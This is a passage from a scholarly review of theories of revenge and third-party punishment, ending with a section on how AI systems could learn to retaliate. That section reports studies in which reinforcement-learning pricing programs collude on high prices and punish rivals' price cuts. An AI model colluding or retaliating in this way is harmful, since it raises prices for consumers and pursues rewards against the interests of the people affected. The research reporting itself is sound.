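Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, reply that people may recognise that an encounter is probably one-time and still do well to act as if it weren't, because they might be wrong. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, give the example of someone who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at an airport, then learns at a job interview the next day that the stranger is the head of the department.

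Suppose that helping someone takes 1 unit from you and gives him 3, and that he will help you for as long as you help him. If you meet five times, helping every time leaves you with 5 × (3 − 1) = 10, while refusing from the start gets you 3 the first time and nothing after that. You therefore lose 7 if you mistake this relationship for a one-time encounter, but only 1 if you help someone you never see again. If *p* is the chance that the encounter is a repeated one, helping is the better bet when 7*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in eight. Helping is still the better bet for someone who is 84 percent sure of never seeing the other person again.

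Accepting minor mistakes to avoid serious ones is called error management. To see whether it would evolve, Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Half the pairs met once and half met repeatedly. Each agent received an unreliable clue about which kind of pair it was in and drew the best possible conclusion from it. An inherited number set how often the agent cooperated after concluding that the encounter was one-time. This number started near zero and was free to evolve, although according to the usual theory it should stay near zero.

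| Chance that a "one-time" conclusion is wrong | Average length of a repeated encounter | Chance at which helping breaks even | How often agents evolved to cooperate anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 47% |

The break-even column applies the arithmetic above to each case, assuming a partner who cooperates. Cooperation became nearly universal where the chance of being wrong was well above the break-even figure, and stood at about half where the two were close. In a second set of simulations, the amount of evidence that agents needed before they treated an encounter as one-time could evolve instead. These agents came to cooperate in about 60 percent of encounters that really were one-time, and to defect in only 1 percent of repeated ones.

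Agents in these simulations could stop cooperating with a cheat but couldn't punish him at their own expense, so applying the result to revenge takes a further step. Suppose a trader in Priya's new city overcharges her. As in the earlier example, she loses 3 units by retaliating and gains 3 at each later meeting. If she will deal with him ten more times, letting it pass leaves her 30 − 3 = 27 units worse off than retaliating. If she never sees him again, retaliating leaves her 3 units worse off. She should therefore retaliate if the chance of those further dealings is above 10 percent.

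That leaves out counter-revenge. If the risk of it raises her loss from 3 units to 8, as in the earlier example, the break-even chance rises to 27 percent. Provoking the wrong stranger can do her far more harm than wasting kindness on one. Error management should therefore make people give up revenge more readily than generosity. O'Gorman's students showed the opposite pattern, although the cheat in their case was imaginary and couldn't retaliate.

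### Whether it is a bias at all

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, make the two criticisms in their title. The first, that this reciprocity is unbiased, concerns what error management can explain. An agent who cooperates when the chance of another meeting is 16 percent and the break-even point is 12.5 percent has made a good bet without misjudging anything.

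Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate the difference with a gamble with a 1 percent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 percent chance of losing $1. Almost everyone who accepts loses a dollar, but the gamble is worth about $99 on average, so accepting it requires no false belief. A biased person would overestimate the chance of winning because such chances used to be better.

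The distinction matters because people who punish only in case they meet someone again should stop when they know they won't. Fehr and Gächter's players were told that they wouldn't meet the same free-rider again, and if the chance of meeting again is zero, retaliation isn't worthwhile, however much worse it would be to miss a repeat encounter than to punish needlessly. Error management can explain why they punished only if they doubted what the experimenters told them or had a bias that the information didn't correct. Doubt is quite plausible. Delton and colleagues point out that an experimenter's assurances may compete with signs that the other players belong to one's own community, and students at the same university could reasonably expect to run into each other. But explaining the punishment by a bias returns to the mismatch hypothesis, and to the objection that error management was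 meant to answer.

The fragility objection is that the result depends on which strategies a simulation allows. Delton's agents could play tit for tat or always defect. Zefferman (2014) ran four sets of simulations, and one-time cooperation evolved in two of them but not in the two with a more complex mix of strategies. Delton and Krasnow reply that in those two, defecting at the first meeting was the best policy even in a relationship that was certain to last, so an agent lost nothing by mistaking it for a one-time encounter. This is a fair answer, but it shows how much their model relies on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that reciprocity had already evolved. They asked only what uncertainty would add.

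*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) challenges that assumption with simulations of repeated exchanges in which partners could give any amount, not just cooperate or defect. Cooperation survived only if the researchers ruled out what they call ambiguous reciprocity, giving more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous one did. When such strategies could arise by mutation, they invaded cooperative populations, and increasingly stingy strategies then replaced them. Extending the relationship from 100 exchanges to 1,000 made almost no difference. Competition between groups did not reliably sustain cooperation on its own either, but combining it with repeated exchanges often did.

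If this is right, the mismatch hypothesis and the group explanation each explain something the other leaves out. However, the models are about giving, and a population where people can sacrifice resources to punish stinginess might evolve differently.

### Acting as though somebody will find out

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, give a different reason why people behave in private as if they were in public. Delton's agents examine the evidence and then act against it, whereas Jordan and Rand think people often don't examine it. Others usually find out what we do, checking for exceptions takes effort, and people who seem to calculate before doing the right thing make a bad impression. Assuming by default that one's reputation is at stake can therefore be advantageous. Jordan and Rand call this a reputation heuristic.

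Jordan and Rand imagine a woman who misses her colleagues' collection for a homelessness charity because she is in a meeting. Later, she sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. If her colleagues were there, rebuking him would be a good way to show them that she cares. Jordan and Rand predict that she will be angrier than if she had been able to donate, even though nobody she knows will see what she does.

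The experiments tested this with an anonymous online game in which a "helper" had 30 cents and could give half of it to someone else. Participants rated their outrage, from 0 to 100, at a helper who kept everything. Some did only this, while others also played the helper in a separate game with different people. Sharing money is better evidence of trustworthiness than condemning someone who doesn't share, so if anyone had been watching, the participants who could share would have had less to gain from outrage. In four of the experiments, participants could also pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish helper.

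| | Could not share | Could share |
|---|---|---|
| Average outrage (seven experiments, 8,440 people) | 35.2 | 30.2 |
| Share who paid to punish (four experiments, 6,076 people) | 32% | 27% |

The opportunity to condemn or punish didn't make participants any less likely to share, which suggests that people don't simply do less of anything when they have two things to do. The effects also remained when Jordan and Rand left out people who wrongly thought that other players could affect their pay.

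A more serious possibility is that people who had just kept their own 30 cents felt hypocritical about condemning somebody else for doing the same. About two weeks later, Jordan and Rand invited the participants in their largest experiment back and gave all of them the chance to share. Among the 2,056 who returned, consider first those who shared. The ones who had been able to share in the original experiment had been less angry then than the ones who hadn't, as the reputation account predicts. The difference was larger among those who didn't share when they returned, which suggests that hypocrisy or sympathy with the selfish helper also had some influence. For punishment, the effect among sharers was too small to distinguish from zero, so hypocrisy could explain a good part of the effect on punishment.

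The best evidence for a heuristic is that participants who made mistakes on questions about how the game worked punished noticeably less when they could share, while those who answered every question correctly punished at a fairly low rate either way. The pattern was much the same when participants were compared by their scores on a test made up of problems with tempting wrong answers. In other experiments, a later player really would see what participants had done and decide how much money to trust them with. Careful participants in those experiments were at least as sensitive as careless ones to whether they could share. This is what we would expect if careful people noticed when their reputation was at stake and everyone else assumed that it always was. But some careless participants may not have understood that the game was anonymous. When Jordan and Rand looked only at careless participants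 who knew that other players couldn't affect their pay, the effect remained but was only marginally significant.

When participants could also share, which was a better way to look trustworthy, 27 percent still paid to punish a stranger on another stranger's behalf. Reputation could account for more than the fall of five percentage points, because observers could still have learned something from punishment about people who could also share. But most of the punishment remains unexplained. Participants also said they had been more concerned with thinking of themselves as good people (3.4 on a seven-point scale) than with looking good to others (2.9), so some may have punished for the sake of their self-image.

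The experiments also studied bystanders who wanted to seem trustworthy, so they don't directly test whether victims take revenge to look dangerous. A similar experiment on revenge would give some participants a chance to show that they were tough, then have a stranger cheat each participant in private. If those given the chance took less revenge than the others, it would suggest that people take revenge in private out of a habit of trying to look dangerous.

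### Predictions that could fail

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that doesn't follow from the others.

| Explanation | Its distinctive prediction about punishing strangers |
|---|---|
| Strong reciprocity | People punish more when the offender will go on to deal with other members of their group, however sure they are that they won't meet him themselves |
| Mismatch | Signs that used to mean a lasting relationship increase punishment even when people know that they now mean nothing |
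| Error management | Punishment falls gradually as the evidence for a one-time encounter gets stronger, and rises with what a lasting relationship would be worth |
| Reputation heuristic | People who stop to think punish less in private, and having another way to look good reduces private punishment |

O'Gorman's investment club study is relevant to two of these explanations. Strong reciprocity predicts a stronger wish to punish the cheat when he stays with the group, even if the student is leaving. Error management predicts a weaker wish to punish when either the cheat or the student is moving away. The study found no reliable difference, which is some evidence against both explanations, although the cases were imaginary. The reputation heuristic has done better in experiments designed to test it, but those experiments included no victims.

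The mismatch hypothesis is harder to assess, partly because in its usual form it can explain almost any result. If people punish strangers, its supporters can say that human minds are still adapted to small groups, and if people don't, they can say the experiment must have made it clear enough that the encounter was a one-off. The hypothesis also overlaps with its main rival. As Efferson and colleagues (2024) note, a history of repeated encounters and a history of competition between groups would both lead people to cooperate with members of their own group and be selfish toward everyone else. Both explanations also rest on beliefs about ancestral life that we may never be able to check.

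Researchers could still test the hypothesis if they named the misleading sign in advance and varied it separately from the real chance of meeting again. For example, they could truthfully tell cheated players that the offender was someone they had passed in the waiting room, or someone who had taken part on a different day. All the players would be students at the same university, and none would ever learn who had cheated them. In the past, a person one had just seen was someone one would see again, so the hypothesis predicts more revenge against the person from the waiting room. If there were no difference, defenders of the hypothesis would have to stop citing that sign, and enough such failures would leave little of the hypothesis. Until it passes such tests, the hypothesis offers a way to reconcile an awkward finding with the deterrence account but adds no evidence for that account.

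Jordan and Rand describe third-party punishment as apparently universal across cultures and note that researchers have observed it in field experiments, so it isn't limited to students playing for a few dollars. But this evidence from outside Western universities is of limited help in choosing among the explanations in the table, because they are all about human beings in general and would each lead us to expect it.

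Efferson and colleagues designed an experiment in Papua New Guinea to separate the explanations. People played a one-time game in which they could send money to a partner, who could then send some back, and the researchers doubled whatever was sent. Players reciprocated with partners from their own group in a way that would have built up cooperation. They also reciprocated with outsiders, but gave back less, so cooperation would have declined. The researchers' simulations produced this combination only when agents had evolved with both repeated encounters and competition between groups. If punishment follows the same pattern, people should treat cheats from their own group quite differently from outsiders who cheat, even when they will never meet either again. The experiment didn't test this, because players had no way to pay to punish a partner.

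## How retributive feelings could serve a deterrent function

Each explanation of why people punish strangers is compatible with the punisher simply being angry and thinking the stranger deserves it. When researchers ask people to choose a punishment, most of the answers seem to reflect what people think the offender deserves, which seems to be a problem for the view that revenge serves to deter.

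### Seriousness and publicity

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), described crimes to people and asked how severe the punishment should be. They varied how serious the crime was, which matters to retributivists, and how widely others would hear of the punishment, which matters for general deterrence. The punishments people chose depended mostly on seriousness. Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022), in *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, report that seriousness explained about 26 percent of the variation in punishment in the first of the 2002 studies. The resulting hypothesis, called intuitive retributivism, is that people punish according to desert even if they say they want to deter. O'Connor and Adams, in a commentary on McCullough and colleagues, add that supporters of capital punishment still strongly supported it after seeing evidence that it doesn't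 deter.

Molho and colleagues tested the hypothesis on everyday offences by asking 308 British adults to imagine that someone at a party had harmed another person. The damage was either slight or severe, and either many or few guests would see the participant's reaction. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the offender should be punished, and how much they would confront him or punish him indirectly through gossip and exclusion.

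| | Slight damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| He should be punished | 4.35 | 5.28 |
| Would confront him | 2.04 | 2.65 |
| Would gossip about him or exclude him | 3.41 | 4.04 |

Molho and colleagues found that the seriousness of an offence increased both kinds of punishment, confrontation and gossip, about equally, and that the size of the audience affected neither. They had expected seriousness to matter mainly for confrontation, because a punisher can fit a rebuke to the offence but can't control how far gossip spreads. They had expected an audience to matter mainly for gossip, because everybody learns from gossip what the group won't tolerate. The finding about audiences is very weak evidence, because participants didn't notice the difference in audience size. Those who read the more public version thought it slightly less likely that other guests would know how they had reacted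 (3.3 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale).

As in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, people who said they cared about deterrence were more punitive, while caring about retribution did not predict how punitive they were. Participants were also only imagining what they would do. In a 2016 paper, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach studied real punishment in public places and found that altruistic punishment did not increase with the severity of the norm violation.

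Even if people do punish serious offences more, this is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. Molho and colleagues reason that someone who only wanted to deter would make an example of petty offenders too. That might suit a government, but a victim who takes revenge herself has to weigh what she loses by it against how much the next offence would hurt her. In the earlier inequality, with an 80 percent chance of meeting again, reducing the harm of each repeat offence from 10 units to 1 reduces the benefit of revenge from 12 units to 1.2, which is less than the 3 units she loses by taking it. A well-calibrated avenger would therefore ignore petty offences, much as a retributivist would punish them lightly.

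Sensitivity to publicity is a better test of whether people punish for retribution or deterrence. People who ignore how widely a punishment will be publicized when they set a sentence are probably not trying to deter, but their retributive feelings might still lead to punishments that do.

### Why it can pay not to calculate

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can serve our interests by stopping us from pursuing those interests case by case. Applied to Priya, the argument goes like this:

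1. On her last day at work, punishing Tom would cost Priya more than it could bring her. If she calculates, she does nothing.
2. Tom can work this out as well, so he waits until her last day and then takes the credit for her analysis.
3. Now suppose that Priya can't bear to let a theft pass, and Tom knows it. He expects to lose more than he would gain, so he leaves her work alone.
4. Because people leave her alone, she seldom has to take revenge, and her temper costs her little.

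A disposition to retaliate can benefit a person even if each act of revenge leaves her worse off. In a hypothetical example, a victim loses 10 units from each offence and another 3 if she takes revenge, which brings her no later benefit. Twenty people have a chance to cheat her. If she weighs the gains and losses each time, she never retaliates, ten people cheat her, and she loses 100 units. If she always retaliates, she loses 13 units per offence, so she is better off overall if the disposition deters at least three of the ten, leaving no more than seven who cheat her.

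A retributive motive can deter offenders better than a wish to deter them. Someone who punished only to deter would not punish when she saw that it would deter nobody, and offenders would look out for those occasions. To avoid this problem, the motive has to concern what the offender deserves, or at least something other than the effects of punishing.

Retributive feelings deter offenders only if offenders can tell who has them. If strangers can't distinguish vengeful people from forgiving ones, they will treat both alike, and the forgiving will do better because they avoid the losses that come with taking revenge.

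Anger is also unnecessary when self-interest already gives people enough reason to retaliate. Wiegman reports in *Payback without Bookkeeping* that Frank criticized Trivers's account of moralistic aggression on these grounds, since a player can answer defection with defection just to limit his losses. Anger is useful when the harm a person would suffer by retaliating outweighs the obvious benefits.

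### A stubborn victim and a thief who learns

In Frank's account, offenders foresee what their victims will do, but people often learn by trial and error instead. Morris, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (2017), simulated a thief and a victim to find out when each should adapt to the other and when each should behave the same way regardless.

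An adaptable victim will learn to stop punishing a thief who steals no matter what she does, because punishing him leaves her worse off without preventing further thefts. Likewise, an adaptable thief will learn to stop stealing from a victim who punishes every theft. Each therefore benefits from being stubborn if the other adapts. If both are stubborn, the thefts continue, and punishing each one leaves the victim even worse off.

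A victim has a particular reason not to rely on learning to punish, because she may well give up before she sees any benefit. A thief gains from stealing at once, but a victim who punishes him loses something at once and benefits only later, if he changes his behaviour. According to Wiegman's summary of the simulations, victims are unlikely to learn to punish when doing so involves a loss to them, and a fixed tendency to punish is more likely to evolve if stealing is rewarding.

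This supports Frank's conclusion without requiring much foresight from offenders, who only have to notice that robbing a particular person tends to go badly. It would also explain why some victims keep retaliating even though it hasn't worked so far. But that makes the idea harder to test, because revenge that fails to deter fits the theory about as well as revenge that succeeds.

### Anger that responds to cues

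If revenge deters because it is unconditional, it shouldn't depend on who is watching or whether the two people will meet again. This is a difficulty for both arguments, and it also came up with rejections nobody sees.

Retributive feelings could deter partly because what triggers a feeling need not be what it aims at. Wiegman points out that imperfect signs of a distant benefit can trigger a spiteful motive in someone who isn't seeking that benefit. For example, Priya might get angrier in front of colleagues and still want only to punish Tom for what he did.

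This explains how her motive can be both retributive and sensitive to cues, but Tom can still exploit that sensitivity. If he knows that her anger fades when nobody is watching, he can rob her in private as safely as if she had calculated whether to retaliate. To work as a commitment, her anger therefore shouldn't respond to circumstances he can choose, such as an empty corridor or her last day. It can still respond to how much harm he did and whether he meant it, because forgiving accidents and trifles doesn't make a serious theft safe.

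Frank's argument would explain why O'Gorman's students were just as keen to punish a cheat who was leaving town, and why players keep punishing in the final round of public goods games. It doesn't explain the extra retaliation by Brown's humiliated bargainers or the extra open punishment in Crockett's experiment, because it gives a reason for anger to be rigid in some respects but doesn't predict that it will be calibrated in others.

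Some of the calibration may come from self-control rather than anger. Karremans and van der Wal, in another commentary on McCullough and colleagues, describe studies of children aged 11 and 12. Children with good impulse control forgave friends more readily than non-friends, while those with poor control hardly distinguished between them. If this is typical, people get angry with friends too but hold back because they value the friendship. An offender can't count on that restraint, so the anger may deter him even if the victim usually suppresses it. These are only associations, and children with good self-control may differ in other ways, such as how good their friendships are.

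O'Connor and Adams take the importance of anger as evidence that people don't weigh deterrence when they take revenge. McCullough and colleagues reply that they never meant that people deliberate. On their view, anger processes information about costs and benefits. It can be well designed to deter even if it produces choices that an economist would call irrational, such as rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game.

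### Whether revenge needs a mechanism of its own

Other commentators accept that revenge often deters but doubt that people have an evolved system specifically for it. Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais agree with McCullough and colleagues that anger evolved to deter people who harm us. They think the rest of revenge relies on abilities that serve many purposes, such as taking other people's perspectives, forecasting the future, learning local norms and looking after one's reputation. They point out that onlookers make people more violent, but also make them give more to charity and show more shame. If so, there is no need to suppose that revenge has its own sensitivity to audiences.

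McCullough and colleagues answer that general abilities don't determine how a victim responds. Someone who foresees that a thief will come back could hit him, hide from him or give him a present. Concern for reputation doesn't determine the response either, because a victim could try to become known for staying calm, or even cheerful, when harmed. In their view, deterrence explains why harm makes people angry instead. Even if revenge relies entirely on abilities that evolved for other purposes, we still need to explain how those abilities came to work together to produce useful retaliation.

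This is a good reply to anyone who thinks general intelligence is enough. But Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais already accept that anger serves to deter, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how many mechanisms to count. Their remark about onlookers matters more because it gives another reason to treat audience effects as weak evidence for deterrence.

Dellis and Spurrett suggest that a single system for reciprocity repays both favours and injuries. They would find a separate revenge system more plausible if, for example, brain damage left some people able to return favours but not injuries. McCullough and colleagues agree that such cases would help, but they prefer to distinguish mechanisms by function and regard stopping harm and attracting benefits as different functions. Ross, another commentator, knew of no clear reports of people who had lost the capacity for revenge and forgiveness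 with their other emotions intact.

Dellis and Spurrett also doubt that welfare tradeoff ratios can explain how much revenge people want. Someone with a hostile ratio of one to ten would pay $1 to make an enemy lose $10, or $1 million to make him lose $10 million. Ancient laws instead prescribe definite amounts, such as an eye for an eye. Dellis and Spurrett acknowledge that these laws may have been attempts to stop feuds from escalating. If so, the amounts reflect how much revenge lawmakers would tolerate rather than how much victims wanted.

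### Defending a territory

Wiegman agrees that revenge is an adaptation but thinks it is much older and simpler than McCullough proposes. In McCullough's model, avengers keep track of how much others value them, which requires them to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents. Researchers have found this ability in only a handful of other species. Yet rats that have never fought will attack an intruder in their territory and keep attacking after it adopts a defensive posture, sometimes for almost an hour. Since rats that lose a fight tend to give way in later ones, the intruder has probably learned to give way long before the attack ends. Wiegman concludes that these attacks aren't particularly well suited to deterrence.

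His alternative comes from a model of animal contests called the war of attrition. Two equally strong animals fight over something worth *V*, such as a territory. Both suffer greater losses the longer they fight, and whichever holds out longer wins. If they have no other way to settle the contest, the stable policy is for each to choose at random how long to hold out, with losses that would average *V* if it held out for the full time it chose. Each animal wins half its fights, which is worth *V*/2 per contest. But a fight ends when the first animal gives up, so each also loses *V*/2 on average and gains nothing overall.

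Both animals would do better if whoever arrived first kept the territory. Each would be the owner about half the time, so each would average *V*/2 without fighting. But if owners never defended their territory, an animal that ignored the rule could take nearly everything it wanted. Suppose instead that owners fight back, for a random length of time as before. The rule-breaker still gets *V* when it is the owner, but it gains nothing on average when it is the intruder. Its overall average is *V*/2, no better than if it respected ownership.

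Wiegman thinks payback began as this readiness to fight anyone who broke the rule. It requires only the ability to notice an intruder, not a record of past dealings. It also produces rough proportionality, because an intruder who holds out until the owner gives up loses, on average, exactly as much by fighting as the territory is worth. The opposite rule, under which newcomers always win, could also be stable, but newcomers would then have to enforce it. Wiegman therefore thinks payback evolved to protect whatever rule a population follows rather than the individual who fights.

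The evidence from rats is weaker than it looks, because the longest attacks happen when experimenters leave the intruder in the resident's cage, where it can't leave and so is still intruding. McCullough and colleagues also cite research on several kinds of animal in which retaliation does make the target less likely to do harm again. Protecting a rule by making it unprofitable to break is close to general deterrence, although the benefits go to everyone who follows the rule and nobody has to learn anything.

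Wiegman accepts that later evolution may have adapted an old reflex to new purposes, including deterrence, so the two accounts could describe different periods. The accounts differ on what makes people angry. If payback is a response to broken expectations in general, people should get angry even when nobody has shown them too little regard, and human infants do get angry when an expected reward fails to arrive. But nothing in the model would make an owner fight harder in front of witnesses. If audiences and future meetings affect human revenge, that sensitivity must have developed later.

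### How easily one can find a function

Finding a use for revenge doesn't show that revenge evolved to serve it. Wereha and Racine object that revenge might occur in every society because children everywhere grow up among people who sometimes harm them, not because it is an adaptation. McCullough and colleagues reply that evolved mechanisms also develop through experience, and that merely calling development complex yields no predictions. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since Wereha and Racine don't need a rival prediction to show that universality is poor evidence of adaptation.

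Even if revenge is learned, its function could still be deterrence, since learned habits can have functions too. But simulations by Morris and colleagues suggest that victims seldom learn to retaliate when they have to give something up to do it.

Gintis objects that revenge is common even when it can't affect anyone's reputation. McCullough and colleagues defend the mismatch hypothesis with the example of yellow-bellied marmots in Colorado. These marmots still stop feeding and hide when they see a life-sized picture of a wolf, although farmers and ranchers had wiped out the wolves there by the 1930s. But biologists know that wolves used to live alongside these marmots, and we have no such record of our ancestors' dealings with strangers.

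Revenge may come from more than one emotion. Sell proposes that the function of anger is to make someone treat us better, while the function of hatred is to weaken or remove someone whose existence is bad for us. Hatred can serve its function without the target knowing, so it could explain secret punishment. McCullough and colleagues welcome this proposal. But it makes the theory even more flexible, because open punishment could then count as evidence for anger and hidden punishment as evidence for hatred, whatever people do. Sell reduces this problem by making further predictions. For example, apologies should do little to calm hatred, and people with little bargaining power should be more inclined to hate those who mistreat them and to look for ways to harm them covertly.

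McCullough and colleagues also build their conclusion into their definition of revenge. They count harm in return for harm as revenge only if it comes from a mechanism that evolved to deter. Payback with any other origin is then not revenge, so no example of it could show that revenge has a different function. If revenge were defined simply as harm in return for harm, the deterrence account could turn out to be wrong.

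Testable predictions are a better defence of the deterrence account than a definition is. McCullough and colleagues mention a prediction from a 2012 paper by Burnette and co-workers that people deciding whether to forgive will pay relatively more to learn whether the offender is likely to exploit them again than to learn other things about him. Someone who cared only about what the offender deserved would want to know what he had done and why, but would have no reason to pay to learn whether he was likely to do it again.

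## How an AI system could learn to retaliate

Researchers can often inspect the training that shaped an AI system's behavior, but they can't observe what revenge did for our ancestors. An AI system could learn to retaliate by copying people, or by finding through trial and error that retaliation benefits it. These two routes lead to different predictions about how audiences, future encounters and acknowledgment affect retaliation, and about whether the system would punish in secret.

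### Copying people and learning from reward

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text. If people in that text punish more when others are watching, the model will reproduce that pattern when it continues their stories, although it has no reputation to protect. It will also reproduce pointless punishment. Given the start of a story about Priya's last day and her confidential form, an accurate model will have her cut Tom's bonus about as often as human writers would.

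But stories aren't a fair sample of behaviour. People who let an offence pass seldom write about it, and in Molnar's collection of revenge stories, readers preferred those in which the offender learned the reason for the revenge. A model that learns from popular stories might therefore put more weight on the offender's understanding than real avengers do.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring a higher reward, a number its designers define. If punishing lowers the reward now, the program should keep punishing only if doing so raises the reward later. The earlier inequality therefore applies to the encounters the program had in training. An audience should affect whether the program punishes only if observers later treated it better because of what they had seen, and an apology should affect this only if it predicts better treatment.

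Secret punishment works differently when the offender, like the punisher, is a program that learns from reward. A person learns nothing from a loss he can't trace, but a lower reward changes the program's behaviour even if it can't tell where the loss came from. The penalty fails to teach the offender only if it never affects the offender's reward. Imposing such a penalty doesn't benefit the punisher, so a punisher that learns from its own reward should stop doing it.

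| Condition | Learned from human text | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Others are watching | More punishment, as in the text | More punishment only if observers in training reacted to it |
| Another meeting is likely | The human pattern, which seems weak | More punishment, if the program can tell long relationships from short ones |
| The offender acknowledges the punishment | Important even if nothing follows from it | Important only as a sign of better treatment |
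| The penalty can't teach the offender anything | Less punishment, but still some | None, unless the program gains from others doing badly |

### Programs that answer a price cut

The best-known example of learned retaliation comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and could see only the two prices from the previous period, which made 225 possible situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation and usually chose the price with the highest estimate. It also chose prices at random, often at first and then less as training continued.

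This method is called Q-learning. After each period, the program revises one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight given to the next period relative to this one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimate for undercutting the rival is 6. The program undercuts and makes a profit of 0.35, but the rival responds by cutting its own price, and the best estimate in the resulting price war is 5. If α is 0.15 and γ is 0.95, the estimate for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 5), or about 5.87. After enough such falls, the program stops undercutting.

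In the main experiment, average profits were about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases the price war ended within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program cut its price to about 1.54, and the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent. More than 95 percent of forced cuts were unprofitable. The response hardly depended on the size of the original cut, whereas people mostly fit punishment to the seriousness of the offence.

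The discount factor plays the same role as the continuation probability *w* in the earlier inequality. At 0.95, all later periods together count 19 times as much as the present one. At 0.35, they count only about half as much, so a price war is a small deterrent. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the extra profit dropped from over 80 percent of the gap to 16 percent, and most of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. Programs also made only modest extra profits when they couldn't remember past prices and so couldn't retaliate.

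This is roughly what the deterrence account predicts, but extra profit rose slightly again as the discount factor fell below 0.35, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Profit is also only an indirect measure of how hard the programs retaliated. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Algorithmic collusion* that such programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible.

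In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs again punished price deviations, and the most successful learned to repeat a choice that had gone well and change one that had gone badly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning programs learn a much harsher strategy, charging competitive prices forever after a single deviation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that, in some runs, programs built on neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning programs did.

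### Whether the price wars deter

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars just as price cuts do, even though a firm that raises its price helps its rival by sending it customers.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched learning off. A one-period price cut was again unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when the researchers forced a program to raise its price, its rival cut prices in 94 percent of pairs. In 89 percent of pairs, prices returned to the same point or the same cycle from all 225 situations, so their return after a price cut doesn't show that the programs had a rule for dealing with rivals that undercut them.

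The most profitable offences also remained profitable despite the retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each program's best plan against its partner's fixed responses and found that it would have raised long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that programs lost only about 0.2 percent on average from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure allows for only one departure from the usual policy, while theirs allows for repeated departures. They think high prices last because the programs stop experimenting before they discover what they could gain by undercutting.

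They also had each program play against an opponent that would keep its price high until the program undercut it, and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut it. These programs evidently hadn't learned the general lesson that undercutting a punisher is a bad idea.

Deterrence is still possible, because a program that responds to every unexpected price can make undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the response discourages the simplest kind of undercutting. Calvano and colleagues also noticed that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a mechanical return to the usual price. But if deterrence had shaped the response, we would expect the programs to treat a favour differently from an offence. The experiments are therefore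 better evidence that reward can produce behaviour that looks like retaliation than that it produces retaliation calibrated to deter.

### Learning to pay for punishment

A firm that cuts its price in a price war also wins customers, so its response isn't purely a punishment. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn at once in a shared environment, can add a separate action that lowers both another program's reward and the punisher's own.

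Programs often fail to learn how to use punishment. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of learning methods in several games, including one in which two programs collect coins. A program that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point, and the other program loses 2. With several methods, the programs still took each other's coins even though they could punish each other. Another method gave programs a bonus for punishing according to a shared norm, and they ended up punishing everything and never learned to collect coins.

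Tang and colleagues therefore built the calibration in. Their program first learns which actions by others harm it most. It then punishes those actions with a probability equal to the share of all the periods counted so far in which punishment worked, so three failures in the first four periods bring it down to one in four. The method outperformed the others, but the adjustable probability contributed little to the group's earnings. Without it, earnings in the coin game were 24.62 instead of 24.63, while without the part that recognises harm they were 0.01. (These earnings leave out what the programs spent on punishing, so they would miss any savings from punishing less.)

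In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) had groups of five programs play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and let them punish one another. In one version, punishing a defector lost a program 3 points on balance but improved its public reputation, which other programs could use to choose partners. No group in this version learned to punish or cooperate. When punishing a defector instead gained a program 2 points on balance, every group learned to do both. This agrees with the simulations by Morris and colleagues, in which victims seldom learned to punish at a loss.

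The failure in the unprofitable version is only weak evidence against the idea that an audience makes punishment worthwhile, because the programs had little chance to learn to avoid cheating punishers. Reputation was a single score that rose by one for cooperating and by two for punishing a defector, so a high score didn't distinguish punishers from frequent cooperators. In the version where victims punished their own partners, a program choosing whether to defect was given only its own last move and its partner's, not this score.

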